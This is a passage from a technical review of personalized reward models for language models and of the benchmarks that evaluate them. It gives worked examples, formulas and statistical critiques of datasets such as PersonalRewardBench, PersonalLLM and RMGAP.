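Suppose one prototype stands for keeping parents at home and another for protecting the carer's health. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal point on the line between the two, nearer to the home-care prototype. A learned function $f$ transforms both the responses and the ideal point before the model measures the distance between them, because raw embeddings may not reflect what people regard as similar. In another version of PAL, the ideal point also depends on the prompt. The "reward" in the distance version is the squared distance, so a lower number means a better response, and an evaluator who doesn't reverse the sign will get every result backwards.

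For a new user, Chen and colleagues keep the map and the prototypes fixed and fit only the $K$ weights. If the user has made no choices yet, PAL can start from the average of its training users, which gives every new user the same ranking.

LoRe and PReF use the weighted sum from the discussion of MRMBench, in which the features $f_k(x,y)$ of a response are the same for all users and the weights $w_k(u)$ are specific to each user. MRMBench's dimensions came with labels, but LoRe and PReF have to learn both the features and the weights using only a record of which responses each user chose.

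Suppose training has found two features, brevity and detail, and the reward model scores a short and a long response to the question about the ailing father on each. The weights are 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on detail for the first user, and the reverse for the second.

| Response | Brevity | Detail | Reward for the first user | Reward for the second user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 1 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 |
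| Long | 1 | 3 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 |

The short response leads by 2 points for the first user, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 88% chance that this user picks it. The long response leads by 1 point for the second user, which gives a 73% chance that this user picks it. The features are the same in both columns, so the preference reverses only because the weights differ. A model that gave everyone equal weights would score the short response 2.5 and the long one 2.0, and would be wrong about the second user.

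Suppose a third user puts an unknown weight $w$ on brevity and $1-w$ on detail. The short response's lead for this user is $3w - 2(1-w) = 5w - 2$, which is positive when $w$ is above 0.4. If the user picks the short response, the best-fitting value is $w = 1$, because a larger $w$ always makes that choice more probable. That value means the user cares only about brevity, which is far too strong a conclusion to draw from one choice. If the user then sees another pair, in which the short response leads by 1 in brevity but trails by 4 in detail, the short response's lead is $5w - 4$. Picking the long response this time moves the best-fitting value from 1 to 0.6, and the model would now give the user a 73% chance of picking the short response in the first pair.

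With *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), developers can replace an existing reward model's final layer with one that outputs several numbers instead of one. They then fit this layer and all the training users' weights together. For a new user, they keep the layer fixed and fit only that user's weights, as in the example. Because the weights are never negative and add up to one, a response that scores highest on every feature gets the highest reward for every user. The model can therefore represent a user who dislikes detail for its own sake only if training has found a feature that rises as detail falls.

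*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, which allows negative weights. Its training data form a table with a row for each user, a column for each pair of responses and the user's choice in each cell. A standard method for splitting a table into two smaller ones gives a first estimate of the weights and features, which further training refines. This assumes that several users have judged the same pairs. If all users write their own prompts, each column has a single entry, and the model can relate two users' tastes only through similarities between different prompts. Different sets of features can also produce identical predictions, because one can mix the features together and adjust the weights to compensate. A developer who calls one feature "brevity" is therefore interpreting it and has to check that interpretation.

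PReF differs from LoRe mainly in how it handles new users. It shows each new user 10 to 20 pairs of responses rather than waiting for choices to accumulate. It picks each pair based on the user's previous answers, so that the weights that are still plausible give predictions that differ as much as possible. Ideally, a language model writes both responses for this purpose.

### Personas and checklists

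SynthesizeMe, a method by Ryan and colleagues, addresses the problem that one choice can have several explanations. A language model receives a prompt and two responses, predicts which one the user preferred, and explains why. The model has no information about the user at this stage, so its explanations are speculative. The procedure discards those that led to a wrong prediction. If the user picked a short response in favour of home care, "prefers brevity" and "believes children should care for their parents" are both kept.

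To choose between such explanations, SynthesizeMe holds out some of the user's choices. It builds ten sets of explanations from random subsets of the remaining choices, uses each set to predict the held-out choices, and keeps the set that predicts best. If the user elsewhere picked a long response supporting home care over a short one opposing it, the brevity explanation would get that choice wrong. A language model then turns the selected explanations into a persona, a short description of the user. Using the persona, SynthesizeMe runs ten more trials to select the past choices that work best as demonstrations. The persona and demonstrations, which people can read, go into the prompt of an LLM judge or a trained reward model. Ryan and colleagues tuned the instructions for writing personas on PRISM users and found that they also worked for users of Chatbot Arena.

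The check on explanations is unreliable when few choices are set aside for it. If ten sets of explanations were all worthless and their predictions were coin flips, there would be a 94% chance that at least one set predicted two choices correctly. With five choices set aside, the chance that at least one set predicted them all falls to 27%, but users with only five pairs in total can't spare that many.

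Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, object to using the same persona for every question, because someone may want brevity while driving and expressiveness in a casual chat. Their model writes a new persona for each question, using the question itself, three of the user's past choices and any preferences the user has stated. It then lists weighted criteria and scores each response against them. For one user's question about moral responsibility, philosophical engagement was worth 15 points out of 100. When the same user asked for music recommendations, the model left out that criterion and made creativity worth 10 points.

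P-GenRM first learns to imitate analyses written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3. During reinforcement learning, it gets one point for scoring the user's chosen response higher and up to half a point if an LLM judge finds that its analysis covers the user's stated preferences. These stated preferences are therefore training targets, and the finished model can work without them. A final training stage adds harder pairs.

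Inferences from three choices are bound to be noisy, so P-GenRM can also average several attempts and borrow from similar users. Zhang and colleagues sort users into 50 clusters, which they call prototypes, and assign a newcomer to the nearest one. With $m$ attempts for the user and $n$ similar users, a response's final score is

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j^{\text{own}}(y) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\text{similar}}(y)$$

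The two averages count equally. Suppose that the user's own analyses score the home-care response 7 and the care-home response 6, while those of similar users score them 5 and 8. The care-home response wins with a total of 14 against 12, even though the model inferred from this user's own choices that they would prefer home care. Adding similar users' scores may well help when the model can infer little from those choices, but it works against anyone who differs from the users they appear to resemble. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they used the similar users' scores alone.

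In *P-CHECK*, Seo and Lee (2026) tested whether language models can infer a user's criteria from the user's history. They gave four models the history and two checklists, one justifying the response the user chose and the other justifying the one the user rejected, and asked which checklist explained the user's choice. The models did little better than guessing. When given the right checklist, the same models predicted choices much better, and they improved far more than when given a persona drawn from the user's history and labelled choices. This suggests that models can apply a user's criteria fairly easily but have difficulty inferring them.

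P-Check therefore trains a small language model to write checklists. A larger model first summarises each training user's history. It then lists criteria that the chosen response meets and the rejected one fails. Many such criteria concern general quality, such as clear writing, so Seo and Lee need a way to find the personal ones. They pick other users with very different preferences, generate responses that would suit those users, and add them to the rejected response as a comparison set. An LLM judge scores every response from 1 to 10 on every criterion. If $S$ is a response's total score and $S_{-c}$ its total without criterion $c$, the importance of $c$ is

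$$\frac{S_{-c}(\text{comparison set})}{S_{-c}(\text{chosen})} - \frac{S(\text{comparison set})}{S(\text{chosen})}$$

where the comparison set's score is an average over its responses. Take a checklist with two criteria, "acknowledges the user's sense of duty" and "is clearly written". The chosen response scores 9 on both, and the comparison set averages 3 on duty and 9 on clarity. The full ratio is 12/18, or 0.67. Without the duty criterion it rises to 9/9, so duty has an importance of 0.33. Without the clarity criterion it falls to 3/9, so clarity comes out at −0.33, which Seo and Lee raise to zero. In the terms of the previous section, the calculation favours criteria that track $d$ over those that track $g$. But no user has confirmed that they would reject the responses written for other people, and for this reason Seo and Lee use those responses only to weigh criteria and never to propose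 new ones.

The small model learns to write the criteria and label each one "essential", "important" or "optional". For a new user it needs only a summary of their history and the current question. An LLM judge scores the response on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores. LoRe also uses a weighted sum, but here the features are in plain words and change with every question.

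### What each method needs from a test

| Method | Needs from each user | For a new user | Tests that cannot exercise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | A few scored or compared responses | Predicts from them without retraining | Those that supply only a written profile |
| VPL | Several labelled pairs | Computes a vector from the pairs | Those with a single labelled pair per user |
| PAL | Labelled pairs | Fits prototype weights, or uses the average user | Those with no past choices, where all newcomers look alike |
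| LoRe | Labelled pairs | Fits feature weights | Those with no past choices to fit |
| PReF | In training, judgements on pairs that others also judged | Shows 10 to 20 selected pairs | Fixed datasets, for its generated questions |
| SynthesizeMe | About 5 to 15 labelled pairs | Writes a persona and selects demonstrations | Those with too few choices to set any aside |
| P-GenRM | Three past choices | Infers criteria and borrows from similar users | Those with one kind of question per user, for its changing personas |
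| P-Check | A history of choices | Summarises it and writes a checklist | The same, for its changing checklists |

Some datasets contain no choices. LaMP-QA, a collection of questions from the Stack Exchange forums, has each user's past questions and the rubric aspects that an ideal answer should meet, but no responses with preference labels. PAL and LoRe cannot fit weights to questions alone. A text-based method can use the interests that the questions reveal, but such a dataset doesn't test how it handles past choices.

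To use LaMP-QA anyway, Zhang and colleagues had six language models answer the questions. Three models, two of them from the same six, scored the answers against the rubric aspects. Zhang and colleagues then checked whether reward models ranked the six language models in the same order as these scores did. A reward model given no information about the user could do well on this test, because the strongest of the six may write better answers for almost everyone. Pairs like those of Ma and colleagues, in which the two answers match in general quality but differ in whether they meet the user's rubric aspects, are better suited to testing methods that write criteria. Testing PAL or LoRe on these pairs also requires other labelled pairs from the same user.

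A method that trains on thousands of choices from PRISM learns what PRISM users tend to like as well as how they differ. If the evaluator compares it with an untrained LLM judge, both kinds of learning will look like personalisation. A trained personal reward model therefore has to beat a user-blind baseline trained on the same population's choices. Ryan and colleagues also trained such a baseline, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, without information about who made each choice.

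## Tests on real users' recorded choices

The most direct test of a personal reward model is to give it some of the choices from a person who has compared many responses, then check whether it predicts the rest. This requires data that identify who made each choice. Two public collections, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, include this information.

### Who chose, and between what

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type any prompt, read responses from two language models, and vote for the one they prefer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, 2024), so a model's reputation can't sway it. The dataset that researchers use to study individuals has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 people, or about 2.5 each. Only 1,004 of those people made five or more choices. Many visitors come to test the models rather than to get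 help, and the most common subjects are software errors and AI.

PRISM has fewer people but much more data from each. Its 1,396 participants each held five or six conversations and rated every response from 1 to 100. Ryan and colleagues turn these ratings into choices by pairing all the responses a person saw at the same point in a conversation and dropping pairs rated less than 10 points apart. They start with 68,371 pairs, about 49 per person. But that number overstates how much information the data contain about each person. For example, four responses rated 90, 70, 50 and 30 yield six pairs, but the person gave only four ratings, all on one question.

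In both collections, people write their own prompts, so almost every pair of responses has only one judge. The data therefore contain almost no cases where two users disagree about the same pair, and we can't directly calculate the user-blind ceiling, which is the highest accuracy a model can reach without knowing who the user is.

### How PersonalRewardBench selects its pairs

Ryan and colleagues built their benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, from both collections. (Personalized RewardBench, by Ma and colleagues, is a different test.) They removed most of the data in three steps:

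| What remains | Arena pairs (users) | PRISM pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
| Queries open to personalisation | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Pairs on which LLM judges disagree | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (723) |

The minimum of five pairs leaves some choices to learn from and some to predict. To find queries open to personalisation, Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to keep only those where two reasonable people could disagree about which response was better, which removed requests such as sorting seven numbers. They tuned this filter using 100 examples they had labelled by hand, and the tuned version agreed with their labels 83% of the time.

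In the last step, five LLM judges compared the responses in each pair, in both orders, and Ryan and colleagues discarded the pairs on which all five agreed. They wanted to remove pairs in which one response was nonsense, including those in which the user seemed to have picked the nonsense by accident or as a joke.

After the first step, they assigned 40% of users to training, 10% to validation and 50% to testing. The other two steps removed different shares of these groups, so 89 of the 131 remaining Arena users and 378 of the 723 remaining PRISM users are test users. Each user's choices are kept in chronological order, and a method can learn from the first 70% and has to predict the last 30%. The median Arena user has seven pairs, about five to learn from and two to predict.

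### The scores

Ryan and colleagues tested Llama models of three sizes. These are the pairwise accuracies for the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, in per cent with 95% intervals:

| Method | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LLM judge | 56.7 ± 4.1 | 54.4 ± 1.2 |
| Judge with demographic details | not available | 53.9 ± 1.2 |
| Judge with a SynthesizeMe persona only | 53.7 ± 4.1 | 53.8 ± 1.3 |
| Judge with past choices selected by SynthesizeMe | 62.0 ± 4.0 | 57.8 ± 1.3 |
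| Fine-tuned user-blind reward model | 71.5 ± 5.1 | 63.5 ± 1.7 |
| The same model with SynthesizeMe personas | 72.2 ± 5.3 | 64.0 ± 1.7 |

The judge improved because it was given the user's past choices. With only a persona, it did no better than with no information.

The Arena percentages are consistent with a test set of 284 pairs, about three per user. If so, the fine-tuned model got 203 pairs right without personas and 205 with them. The judges' intervals are narrower than the reward models' by about the amount expected if each pair were counted twice, once in each order. Two verdicts on the same pair are not independent, so the judges' scores are probably no more precise than the reward models'.

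### Why the user-blind model nearly ties

The fine-tuned user-blind model beats the plain judge by 15 points on Arena because it learned what people tend to like there by training on tens of thousands of other choices from the same two collections. None of that lead can come from information about individual users. Ryan and colleagues trained the model on everything except the choices it had to predict. That seems to include the test users' earlier choices, but without anything to identify who made them.

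A later experiment shows that this learning transfers poorly to another dataset. Seo and Lee tested an 8B reward model with SynthesizeMe prompts, trained only on PRISM. It scored 62.7% on PRISM but 56.4% on Arena. In the original tests, where the training data included Arena choices, the same kind of model scored 69.7% on Arena, so most of its advantage over a plain judge depended on training with other Arena users' votes.

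The Arena pairs still differ a good deal in general quality $g$, or at least in what Arena users collectively count as quality. The user-blind ceiling on these pairs is probably around 70% or higher, so knowing the individual user could add at most about 30 points, and users' inconsistency reduces that further.

The test could easily have missed a real gain from personas, so it doesn't show that individual taste hardly matters. If the versions with and without personas choose differently on a fifth of the pairs, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 5 points on Arena's 284 pairs and 1.6 points on PRISM's roughly 3,000. The model also had little opportunity to learn how to use a persona, since only 18% of its Arena training examples came with one (59% for PRISM). A persona based on five choices may also be poor. With the two smaller Llama models, adding personas slightly lowered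 accuracy on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues treat the improvements as within the margin of error and recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for LLM judges.

The older personal reward models, GPO, VPL and PAL, did worse than the user-blind one. Across all model sizes, they never exceeded 60.6% on Arena or 58.3% on PRISM. But the user-blind model could also train on the unfiltered data, including people with too few choices to personalise for, so the comparison partly reflects how much data each method could use.

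### Past choices and demographics

On PRISM, the largest Llama judge scored 3.9 points higher with past choices than with demographic details. The smallest did not show this advantage, scoring 55.0% with demographics and at best 52.2% with SynthesizeMe. Zhang and colleagues later ran a simpler comparison, changing only the information in the judge's prompt. An 8B judge scored 52.0% on PRISM with no information about the user, 53.0% with demographics and 56.2% with past choices. A 70B judge scored 54.0%, 54.2% and 57.1%, respectively.

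More choices also helped on Arena, where accuracy rose by almost 0.8 points for each additional past choice from two to fifteen. Five choices were enough to beat the plain judge. The trend is an unreliable guide to accuracy much beyond fifteen choices, because each point on the curve includes only users with at least that many choices, and people who vote fifteen times may be easier to predict for other reasons. On PRISM, accuracy did not rise in the same way. Ryan and colleagues suggest that extra pairs from a PRISM user reveal little new because they mostly come from longer conversations on the same few topics.

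Some of the judge's improvement may come from learning what Arena users like in general rather than what the particular user likes. Any Arena user's choices contain information about these shared preferences, which a judge without special training has not learned. Giving the judge a different user's choices instead would test this explanation.

Ryan and colleagues ran a similar test on the personas, though they did not measure accuracy. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, and the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each persona strongly matched that statement. Personas written by the 70B model matched their own user's statement 56% of the time and a random user's 46 to 47% of the time. The difference is statistically significant, but much of the personas' content would fit almost anyone. When the researchers grouped the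 Arena personas by theme, the largest groups included preferences for analytical depth (93 personas), structured information (82) and accuracy (73). Only eight personas mentioned humour. Almost everyone wants accurate answers, so a persona that mentions accuracy describes $g$ more than $d$.

### What the judges' disagreement selects

The filter keeps pairs that LLM judges disagree about, whatever the reason. The judges may disagree because the choice depends on taste, because one response contains an error that some of them miss, or because the two responses are so alike that the choice is arbitrary.

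In a set of 100 pairs, 60 might have a plainly better response, 20 might depend on taste and 20 might be toss-ups. A reward model that captured every user's preferences perfectly would get 90 right on average, since it can only guess on the toss-ups. If the filter removes only the 60 easy pairs, half of the remaining pairs depend on taste, which the benchmark needs, but the other half are toss-ups, so the perfect model's score falls to 75%.

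The filter also pushes plain judges' scores towards 50% by construction. Suppose all five judges agree with the user on 500 of 1,000 pairs, all disagree with the user on 100, and split on the other 400, where each judge is right half the time. Each judge scores 70% on the full set but 50% on the 400 pairs that the filter keeps. A low score for such a judge is therefore weak evidence of how personal the pairs are. Llama 3.3 70B was one of the five judges and the fine-tuned reward model was not, so the gap between them exaggerates the benefit of fine-tuning. It is fairer to compare the same judge with and without information about the user.

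Judges outside the panel did better on Arena. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.1% in a single run without any information about the user, close to the fine-tuned models, and adding a SynthesizeMe prompt lowered its score to 66.4%. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google may have tuned the model on the public Arena data. The model may also be better at identifying the stronger response, which would mean the filter left in many pairs with a real difference in quality. It scored only 56.5% on PRISM, so users' choices there may depend less on general quality, or more on chance.

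### Later models on the same benchmark

P-GenRM, which writes a new persona and criteria for each question, scores higher. Zhang and colleagues, who built it, also re-ran the older methods. The figures below are for 8B models, and the ± is the standard error over five runs, so a 95% interval would be at least twice as wide.

| Method | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned user-blind reward model | 67.2 ± 2.1 | 63.3 ± 0.6 |
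| The same model with SynthesizeMe | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 62.8 ± 0.9 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 ± 1.9 | 65.3 ± 0.6 |
| P-GenRM, 16 attempts plus 8 similar users | 75.9 ± 1.7 | 68.1 ± 0.7 |
| P-GenRM, 8 similar users only | 66.9 ± 1.5 | 57.7 ± 0.9 |

With a single attempt, P-GenRM beats the user-blind model by 5.5 points on Arena and 2.1 on PRISM, both differences of two standard errors or a little more. This is better evidence for personalisation than the near tie in the original tests, but the two models differ in more than the information they receive. P-GenRM writes out an analysis before scoring, which it learned to do from a stronger model. Averaging 16 attempts might also help a user-blind judge. The tests don't include a baseline version of P-GenRM that had the same training but without any user's history.

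The last row of the table comes closest to a test with someone else's information. When P-GenRM used only the histories of similar users, it lost 5.8 points on Arena and 7.7 on PRISM compared with one attempt based on the user's own history, so the user's own choices clearly affect its judgments. With similar users' histories, it did about as well as the user-blind model on Arena and much worse on PRISM. Part of the loss may come from misleading information, because a model that has learned to follow a history will also follow the wrong one.

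Seo and Lee's checklist method, P-Check, was trained only on PRISM, so Arena tests whether it works on an unfamiliar population. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists P-Check at 65.1% on PRISM and 61.6% on Arena. The Arena score is best compared with those of other methods that never trained on Arena votes, rather than with P-GenRM's higher score. In Seo and Lee's own table, the 8B versions of three such methods, GPO, VPL and PAL, score between 52.0% and 53.9% on Arena.

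### How consistent are people?

How close a score of 75.9% is to the highest possible score depends on how often users would make the same choice again. In the earlier example, where users repeated 80% of their choices, no model could score above 89%. By the same calculation, the limit is 82% if users repeat 70% of their choices and 77% if they repeat 65%.

PersonalRewardBench has only one judgement per pair, so it can't be used to calculate how often users would make the same choice again, but the scores imply a minimum. If a model can predict 75.9% of choices, users would have to repeat at least 63% of them ($0.759^2 + 0.241^2$), or the choices would be too random to predict that well. For PRISM, the best score of 68.1% implies that users would repeat at least 57%. The true rates could be much higher.

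Dropping PRISM responses with nearly equal ratings removes the closest choices, which should make the remaining ones more repeatable. Keeping only the pairs on which the judges disagree probably has the opposite effect. People's consistency on ordinary pairs might therefore overstate their consistency on this benchmark, so evaluators should measure it by showing people pairs from the benchmark twice.

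### Rankings for individual Arena users

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tested whether individual Arena users like the same language models as everyone else. They ranked the models separately for each of the 115 users with at least 25 votes, once with the Bradley-Terry formula and once with Elo ratings, a system from chess that adjusts two players' ratings after every game. They then measured how well each user's ranking matched the overall one, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

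The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo (95% interval 0.39 to 0.48) and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry (−0.01 to 0.10). For 57% of users the Bradley-Terry correlation was below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that aggregate rankings fail to capture most people's preferences.

There are too few votes to support that conclusion. Users sent 59 different queries on average, and each comparison showed two of the 20 models, so a typical user saw each model about six times. A win rate based on six comparisons has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. If all users had the same preferences and the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, a user's ranking would still correlate with the true one at only about $15/\sqrt{15^2+20^2} = 0.6$. For a user with 35 votes, the correlation would be about 0.5. The Elo result is not far below that.

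Both methods used the same votes, so the large difference between their results is also a warning sign. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preference. It is also known to be unstable with few comparisons, because a model that wins both of its two appearances gets an unlimited score. Their significance tests compare the correlations with zero, the value expected for a random order. A more informative test would repeatedly draw 59 votes at random from the whole crowd and measure how much lower the real users' correlations are than those from the random draws.

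Two users' rankings of models can differ reliably because the users ask for different things, even if they have the same taste in responses. A programmer and a novelist, for example, could agree about every pair of responses and still prefer different models. Gârbacea and colleagues find that users differ widely in topics and writing style, and use both to predict their rankings. A personal reward model has to capture differences in how people choose between the same two responses, which can't be separated in these rankings from differences in what people ask.

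### UXBench Pro

A newer benchmark, *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), uses logs from a large Chinese AI assistant to pair 1,000 user queries with profiles of the people who sent them. Each profile has seven coarse entries (feedback habits, age, device price, amount of AI use, life stage, region and schooling) but no record of the user's past choices.

The labels differ between its parts. On the 1,000 main queries, a personal reward model compares the assistants' answers, and a second model plays the user and continues the conversation. Even when the reward model received the user's profile, it preferred answers written without the profile 54.8% of the time. The value of this finding depends on how well the reward model predicts real people's preferences.

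To check this, Hong and colleagues built URM-Bench, a set of 800 pairs labelled from users' behaviour. When users asked for a new version of an answer, or received two answers at once, the one they selected counted as the chosen response. On these pairs, the reward model scored 76.9% without the profile and 81.9% with it. General-purpose models acting as judges scored between 55% and 65% without the profile. The profile helped mainly on the 200 pairs where the chosen response was better because its style suited the user. All 19 models improved on those pairs, by 10.7 points on average. They hardly improved on the 200 pairs that concerned users' long-term preferences, where one might have expected a profile to help most.

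Hong and colleagues also ran the control missing from PersonalRewardBench. Replacing the profile with meaningless text changed the reward model's accuracy by 0.1 points, while reversing all seven profile entries changed it by 7.3 points. So accuracy depends on the profile's content, not just on the presence of extra text.

It is less clear that the profile captures anything personal. Ten human annotators judged the same pairs, apparently without seeing the profiles, and matched the users' choices 82.7% of the time. On the style pairs they matched 80.7%, while the reward model scored 62.0% without the profile and 76.0% with it. If strangers can tell from the conversation alone which answer the user preferred, most of these pairs do not depend on individual taste. The profile may help mainly by supplying what the model fails to infer from the conversation.

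## Tests with simulated users and stated preferences

In records of real users' choices, almost every pair of responses has only one judge, and nobody knows how often that judge would make the same choice again. Simulated users avoid both problems. Researchers can have a thousand of them rank the same responses, create as many preference reversals as they want, and find the user-blind ceiling by counting. They also know which responses each simulated user prefers, because they wrote the rule that determines it. But real people's preferences may not follow any such rule.

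### Users mixed from reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and had eight leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answer each one. Because all eight are strong, their responses should differ less in general quality than the pairs in ordinary training data. Ten public reward models then scored every response. The reward of simulated user $i$ is a weighted sum of the ten scores:

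$$R_i(x,y)=\sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b(i)\,\mathrm{RM}_b(x,y)$$

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of splitting a whole into random shares, so they are never negative and add up to one. When the distribution's parameter $\alpha$ is large, each user weights the reward models almost equally, so users agree with one another, but when it is tiny, each user's preferences nearly match those of a single reward model. Zollo and colleagues mostly use $\alpha = 0.05$, which is close to the single-model extreme. At that value, if you pick a reward model twice at random, in proportion to a user's weights, you get the same one 70% of the time on average.

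These users often disagree. In a population of 1,000, the most popular of the eight responses won a majority on only about half of the prompts, and at least five responses were somebody's favourite on roughly 60%. For comparison, when Zollo and colleagues had one reward model score the responses on behalf of 1,000 written personas, the most popular response won a majority on close to 90% of prompts, and at least five were somebody's favourite on only about 30%.

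Disagreement alone proves little, since users who chose at random would disagree even more. But the simulated users disagree more on prompts with words like "imagine" or "poem" than on prompts that start with "who" or "when", as one would expect. The distribution of their answers to OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions, was also close to the public's. It scored 0.839 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study.

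However, that standard is easy to meet. When compared with the answers of people earning less than $30,000, the simulated users' answers scored 0.838, and those of ada, a small early OpenAI model, scored 0.833. The measure also compares whole populations one question at a time, so the score would stay the same even if the simulated users swapped answers at random on every question and none of them held a coherent set of views.

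There are stronger reasons to doubt that mixtures of reward models resemble people. Developers train reward models to predict what people generally prefer, so when ten of them disagree about which responses are good, part of the disagreement is error in estimating $g$ rather than a difference in taste. One prompt in the dataset asks for five words that rhyme with "cat", and the eight responses are nearly identical lists. Most people would have no preference, but a simulated user almost always has a favourite. Judging by its name, one of the ten scorers is a cost model, which developers train to measure harm. If all ten score one response above another, every simulated user also prefers that response.

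The simulated users also fit exactly the mathematical form that LoRe assumes for people's preferences. A method built on that assumption has an advantage here that it may not have with real users.

Zollo and colleagues used their simulated users to test chatbots, not reward models. They showed an 8B Llama model up to five of a user's past prompts with responses that the user liked or disliked, and scored the model's next response with that user's formula. Showing only liked responses worked best. Even disliked responses falsely labelled as liked were better than no examples, because they came from stronger models that the 8B model could imitate, so some of the improvement was in general quality rather than personalization. When a user's past prompts were irrelevant to the new one, using examples from the most similar of 10,000 other users helped slightly.

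Zollo and colleagues offer the benchmark as a place to develop methods, and don't claim that their simulated users represent real people accurately. That seems a fair use, because a method that can't recover a user's tastes from perfectly consistent choices is unlikely to recover them from people's inconsistent ones.

### One request for each response

Another way to know the right answer is to write the preference down. Zhou and Li (2026) did this in *RMGAP* for 1,097 test items: 397 in chat, 253 in writing, 225 in reasoning and 222 in safety. For each item, they took an existing prompt, such as a request to define "armed robbery", and selected four style profiles. Each profile sets a level from one to five for formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Any two profiles in an item differ by at least eight levels, summed across the five dimensions. Language models from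 a pool of seven wrote one response to fit each profile.

A model then read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response would be the best of the four. For example, the terse, formal response suits someone who needs a precise definition of armed robbery for legal documents, while the long, chatty one suits someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Models also paraphrased each new prompt twice, so each item has four responses and twelve prompts. Two language models reviewed the items, a third settled disagreements, and people inspected a fifth of the data.

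The benchmark uses three measures. Pairwise accuracy compares the chosen response for a prompt with each of the other three. Best-of-N accuracy requires the chosen response to beat all three. Ranking consistency is how often a model ranks the four responses in the same order for a prompt and both its paraphrases.

Under this design, a model that ignores the prompt gets exactly 50% of pairwise comparisons right and has a Best-of-N accuracy of exactly 25%. It gives each of the four responses the same score on every prompt. Any two responses, A and B, are compared twice, once on the prompt written for A and once on the prompt written for B. The model ranks them the same way both times, so it is right exactly once. Across the six pairs, that makes 6 correct comparisons out of 12. The response with the highest score is the right choice for one prompt in four. As with any preference reversal, these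 accuracies stay the same even if some responses are better in general.

This proof assumes that no two responses get the same score. Zhou and Li count ties as errors, so a model that often gives equal scores can fall below both floors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 30.0% and 9.6% when asked to rate each response from 1 to 10. If it was right at least as often as wrong when its ratings differed, at least 40% of its comparisons were ties.

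Among 24 model set-ups, the best pairwise accuracy is 69.97% and the best Best-of-N accuracy is 49.27%. The first is 40% of the way from its floor to a perfect score, and the second is 32% of the way. The two scores come from different models, though the leading models rank in almost the same order on both measures. The table gives results in per cent for several scoring methods.

| Model | Pairwise | Best-of-N | Consistency |
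|---|---|---|---|
| Any scorer that ignores the prompt | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Random ranking | 50 | 25 | 0.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, trained reward model | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranks all four at once | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranks all four at once | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probability of answering "yes, good" | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, rates each from 1 to 10 | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
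| DeepSeek-V3.2, rates each from 1 to 10 | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |

An 8B reward model thus matches the accuracy of a judge almost thirty times its size and is far more consistent. Some of the judges' inconsistency may come from response order rather than paraphrasing, because Zhou and Li shuffle the four responses each time a judge ranks them. A judge biased towards the first response would rank them differently even if the prompt stayed the same.

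High consistency is not enough by itself, because a model that ignores the prompt is guaranteed to have it. Zhou and Li also tested two implicit reward models from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A response's reward is how much more probable the training made it. Both models were as consistent as the best trained reward models, at 56% and 59%, but their pairwise accuracy was only 54% and 55%. We would expect this pattern from models that give the prompt little weight.

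Results also vary by domain. The Skywork model scores about 73% on chat and safety, 67.7% on writing and 65.9% on reasoning. Zhou and Li suggest that proofs and code leave little room for style, so the four responses are harder to tell apart. But Qwen3-235B, which ranks all four at once, scores 70.6% on reasoning and does worst on writing, at 65.6%, so the responses alone can't explain the difference. Writing responses are by far the longest, averaging 1,454 tokens, which may make it harder for judges to compare four of them.

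RMGAP has a more basic limit as a test of personal preference. Its prompts describe what the user needs, and almost anyone who needed a definition for a court document would want the formal one. In the earlier notation, a new prompt changes $x$ and leaves out $u$. General quality $g(x,y)$ decides the right answer, so a user-blind reward model could in principle score 100%. The benchmark measures whether a model follows a stated wish, whereas the pairs of Ma and colleagues keep the user's criteria out of the prompt. Personal reward models also need to follow stated wishes, because a persona or checklist is useless to a scorer that doesn't act on it, but they must also infer wishes from what they know about the user.

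### The same prompt in a different context

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, separate the two skills. They keep the prompt fixed and state the preference in an additional text, the context. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true lead of one response over another in context $c$, let $\hat\Delta$ be the model's estimate of a lead, and let $\hat c$ be the context that the model has inferred. Then

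$$\left|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}\right| \;\le\; \left|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c\right| + \left|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}\right|$$
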